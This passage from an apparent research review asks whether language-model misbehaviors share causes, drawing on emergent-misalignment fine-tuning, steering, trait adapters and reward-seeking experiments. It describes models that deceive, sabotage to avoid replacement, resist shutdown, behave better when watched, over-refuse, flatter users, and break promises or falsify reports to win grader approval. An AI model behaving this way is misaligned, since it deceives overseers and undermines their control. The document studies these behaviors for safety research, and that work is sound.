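| Villain-like persona | Many harmful acts, including pointless ones, along with villainous self-descriptions | Depends on whether the situation evokes the character | Suppressing the persona reduces all of them |
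| General compliance | Helping with harmful requests, flattery and obeying hidden instructions, with over-refusal and resisting shutdown at the opposite end | Depends on what the user or the text asks for | Making the model stricter reduces harmful help but increases over-refusal |

The signs of the loadings are informative because a compliant model and a model with a hidden goal can behave alike on some tests and differently on others. Both might help a user commit fraud. But the compliant model should shut down when told to, while a model that needs to keep running to reach its goal should resist. If shutdown resistance had a loading of .8, with the same sign as the loadings of deception and sabotage, it would be hard to explain the factor as general compliance.

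The existing data do not show this pattern. Self-preservation had a loading close to zero in Petrova and Burden's study, but the estimate is so uncertain that it is only weak evidence against a shared survival goal. General compliance fits the high loading for sycophancy, but it doesn't easily explain the even higher loading for long-horizon sabotage, unless the models were following instructions in those scenarios. The trade-off with over-refusal supports compliance much better as an explanation for refusals.

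Researchers could test the cause of sabotage more directly by varying the incentive for it. They could give a model two versions of the same task, one where sabotage would prevent its replacement and one where sabotage would achieve nothing. A model with a survival goal should sabotage more in the first version. A model with a villain-like persona might sabotage in both, and a poorly trained model might fail in both through carelessness. The comparison needs several stories and several ways of preventing replacement, because a model that has read many stories about rebellious AI could imitate them whenever replacement is mentioned, without pursuing any goal.

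The effect of observation is harder to interpret. A model with a hidden goal has a reason to behave better when there are signs that it is being watched. But a model whose safety training used only obvious tests might also behave better in obvious tests, because they resemble its training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the style of the scenario constant and change only whether the misbehavior would be discovered. This change should affect a model that hides its misbehavior to protect a hidden goal much more than one that reacts to the general look of a test.

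A hidden goal could also fail to produce a factor. If all the models had it to the same degree, it would create no differences between them. If different models had different goals, each goal could favor different misbehaviors, and the analysis might find several factors or none. A model with the goal of avoiding retraining might recognize the tests, behave perfectly throughout, and so get one of the best scores on the general factor.

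## Experiments that change one behavior and measure the others

Correlations between misbehaviors fit many causal explanations, so some researchers run experiments in which they change one thing about a model and measure what else changes. For example, a team might train a model to cheat on programming tasks and find that it also lies and sabotages more than a copy given harmless training. Because the copies differ only in their training data, the difference between the datasets is a common cause of all three behaviors in that model, and one the team can manipulate.

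That common cause may still have many parts. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and one dataset could affect lying through some and sabotage through others. Experiments that alter a single direction in a model's internal activity come closer to isolating one cause.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known experiment of this kind gave emergent misalignment its name. Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. The training data contained nothing like this, and copies trained on secure code did not behave this way. About 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with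 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer measure of how far the misbehavior spread.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a wider set of tests. Higher percentages in the table mean better behavior.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
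| TruthfulQA | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Machiavelli (ethical choices in text games) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Completing 240 neutral sentence openings | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Four of the five scores were 13 to 23 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, which is good evidence of a common cause. Part of the gap on TruthfulQA exists because training on secure code raised that score, but the model trained on insecure code still scored 12 points below the original model.

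Training on insecure code made GPT-4o more deceptive but hardly changed how often it refused harmful requests, although refusals had plenty of room to fall. This fits the item-response results, where truthfulness was nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. The result is also hard to explain if every kind of misbehavior has a single cause.

### Differences between models and training lengths

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, most of them with two random seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' completions of the 240 sentence openings from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Their average scores were 3.7 and 1.1 points lower, respectively, after insecure code than after secure code. Three other models became significantly more misaligned with one seed,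 and the remaining seven did not.

Larger models tended to be more susceptible (r = .67, including GPT-4o). With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .2 to .9, and the result depends heavily on a few very large models. Size does not fully explain susceptibility, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has as many parameters as the instruction-tuned version but became misaligned with only one seed.

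These results seem to conflict with those of Weckauff and colleagues, whose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model often gave harmful responses after training on insecure code, but the difference could easily come from how the two studies measured misbehavior. Weckauff and colleagues counted a prompt if any of ten responses was harmful, which detects much rarer misbehavior than Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of average scores.

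The length of training also matters. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when it was not yet significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. Their method makes early stopping look somewhat better than it is, because they searched for the last such checkpoint, and a small real effect can go undetected. Still, the DeepSeek results show that a model can learn to write insecure code well before it starts to misbehave broadly, so the two behaviors do not have to come from the same change in the model.

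Different kinds of broad misbehavior also often appeared separately. Of about 24 runs, scores fell significantly on the sentence openings in 7 and on TruthfulQA in 13, but only 5 runs showed both drops. We would expect about 4 to show both even if the two problems were unrelated. This evidence is rough because counting significant results ignores the size of each effect, but it gives little support to the idea that insecure code acts on one general trait in every model.

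Training on reckless medical advice had a much broader effect. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence openings, usually well before they had mastered the task. Stopping training early enough to prevent this meant losing more than a tenth of what they had learned. But many of the openings concern harm and safety, as does the medical data, so the result shows less generalization than it first appears to. Only 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful.

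Good behavior may generalize too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely, on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. Scores improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in subjects the training had not covered. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than the insecure-code experiment, because the training targeted several traits at once and each could have improved separately.

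### Directions inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause inside a model by strengthening or weakening one direction in its internal activity while it runs. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI identified directions associated with personas and found that changing them could raise or lower emergent misalignment, as the explanation based on a villain-like persona predicts.

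*The Assistant Axis* describes a related direction in several models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Steering a model toward that role reinforces harmless behavior, and steering it away makes the model more likely to identify as something else.

Steering is the most direct evidence so far that behaviors share a common cause inside a model. However, strong steering can put the model in a state it would never reach in ordinary use, so a direction that controls misbehavior may not be its usual source. *The Assistant Axis* partly answers this objection by showing that, even without steering, a model's movement along the axis predicts when it will slip into harmful or bizarre behavior.

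A cause can also be active only in certain contexts. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes in the training data. The model was misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food, but otherwise behaved normally. Within those prompts, one cause seems to affect many behaviors. A benchmark that never mentions the sea would miss the misalignment, so a factor analysis of its results would make the model look as well behaved as any other.

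### Trait adapters and their side effects

An adapter is a small set of weight changes that researchers train separately and add to a model. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) made adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each adapter changed its target trait the most but also changed others. Adding two adapters together produced roughly the sum of their effects.

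In Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters also changed safety-relevant behavior. Lower agreeableness made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, which is consistent with the team's definition of agreeableness as including concern for others as well as compliance. Higher agreeableness reduced harmful help but increased over-refusal, the same trade-off that dominates the refusal benchmarks. Raising agreeableness and conscientiousness together reduced harmful help with little extra over-refusal. The trade-off between models is therefore not a fixed limit, since some changes can make a single model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

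The sycophancy results show why these experiments need controls. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, the adapter for higher agreeableness changed how often the model apologized. But a control adapter, trained with instructions not to change any of the five traits, had almost as large an effect. Most of the apparent effect of agreeableness on these apologies could therefore come from the training procedure.

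Opposite adapters offer a way to separate the two. If two traits share a cause, raising and lowering one of them should move the other in opposite directions, while a side effect of the procedure should move it the same way both times. Let u be the change in the second trait when an adapter raises the first, and d the change when an adapter lowers it. If the two adapters are about equally strong:

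effect linked to the trait = (u − d)/2

side effect of the procedure = (u + d)/2

Suppose that an adapter trained to raise boldness lowers caution by .3 points, and one trained to lower boldness lowers caution by .5. The effect linked to boldness is half the difference between these changes, +.1, and the side effect is their average, −.4. A researcher who trained only the adapter that raises boldness would conclude that boldness reduces caution. The same arithmetic separates trait from response bias when a questionnaire has forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

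Baines and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for traits specific to language models. They generated 2,500 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and simulated users, combining 25 types of user with 100 scripts. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. A factor analysis with oblimin rotation gave four factors, which the team called tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The factors had alphas from .72 to .87 and partly reappeared in other models.

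The team then trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and another to lower it. The first worked, while the second had a weaker and less specific effect. Both also lowered epistemic caution, so at least part of that change is probably a side effect. The experiment is a useful example for research on misbehavior because it tries to change a factor after finding it. But the four factors come from one model's questionnaire answers, so they may not describe how models differ from each other.

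### How one reward can spread several traits

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an exact expression for this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and let E be the average over responses, weighted by their probabilities before the step.

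The average level of the trait is E[s] before the step and E[ωs] after it, since each response now counts ω times as much. The probabilities add up to 1 both times, so E[ω] = 1. Therefore:

change in trait level = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. A second term appears if the same response can have different trait scores before and after the step. That can happen when s measures the model's internal activity, but not when s depends only on the text.

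For example, suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and flatters the user in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Flattery rises from 50% to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, although the reward depended only on correctness. If training continued until all the answers were correct, without changing the proportion of correct answers that flatter the user, flattery would reach 60%.

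The same step raises every other trait that is more common in correct answers. If those answers also tend to sound overconfident, then overconfidence and flattery will rise together, even if neither causes the other. Companies that train longer could then release models with more of both. A factor analysis across companies would show that the two traits are correlated, even though no shared trait or goal inside the models explains the correlation.

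To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When the suggestions had been right only 10% or 25% of the time, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on its answers. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

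For traits that depend only on the text, the equation is true by definition, so the close match mainly confirms that researchers can estimate it from samples. Following the suggestions is also a questionable example of a trait that merely accompanies success. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess, so following it helped the model earn its reward. The team's simulation is a cleaner example because it included a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among good answers, and that trait still spread.

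The equation also suggests that traits don't grow just because a model trains on its own text. If nobody selects the text, training shouldn't favor responses that show the trait, so the covariance should be close to zero. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona or belief and trained each new model on text from the previous one. With two of their three training methods, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same.

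Because ω depends on probabilities after the training step, the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns rewards in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward could earn rewards in all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which this habit wins out if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

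### Reward-seeking as a shared cause

A reward-seeker is a model that does whatever it believes its grader rewards. On most tests it looks the same as a model that tries to do the task properly, because graders usually reward good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

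They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents state the opposite. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

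If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points. A model that sides with the developer has a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so the mention of list comprehensions alone cannot produce a gap.

The team applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero. The method also passed a check on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading. That model's grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points, while the gap in a second model with weaker training of this kind changed much less.

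The late checkpoint's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it broke the promise much more than they had early in training. A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result. One disposition therefore seems to affect both coding style and honesty.

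This experiment is the most relevant to the question of goals because it changes what the model expects to gain while keeping the task the same. The late checkpoint was adjusting its behavior to get the grader's approval. We can't tell from this whether it valued approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, and the team's definition deliberately covers both.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not reproduce the result. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

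Reward-seeking would also be hard to recognize in a table of loadings. A reward-seeking model should be honest on tests where it expects a reward for honesty and dishonest where it expects one for finishing the task. Honesty could therefore load in opposite directions on different sets of tests, even though reward-seeking caused both results.

### From one altered model to the differences between released models

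Even a cause that strongly affects one model in the laboratory may have little to do with why released models differ. If a cause has the same effects in every model and is unrelated to other influences, its contribution to the covariance of two behaviors is:

effect on the first × effect on the second × variance of the cause across models

An experiment can measure how moving a model along an internal direction affects two behaviors, but not how much released models vary along that direction. Suppose that moving a model one unit along the direction raises lying by 2 standard deviations and sabotage by 1.5. If released models have a standard deviation of .1 units along it, the direction contributes 2 × 1.5 × .1² = .03 to the correlation between lying and sabotage. To account for the whole correlation of .56 in the four-behavior example, the standard deviation would have to be about .43 units.

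Fine-tuning on insecure code seems a poor explanation for the large differences in how often models refuse requests, since GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests fell by less than one percentage point in that experiment. Reinforcement learning is a more plausible cause of differences between models because companies use different amounts and kinds of it. However, the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and later training could weaken reward-seeking or merely teach a model when to hide it.

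To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could start with a direction that changes several misbehaviors when they steer a model along it. They would then measure where many released models fall along that direction without steering, and test whether those positions account for the correlations between the misbehaviors. Finally, they would steer the worst-behaved models toward the average and check whether all the misbehaviors decreased. Matching a direction across models with different architectures is difficult, and for most of the leading models, only the developers have the access this study would require.
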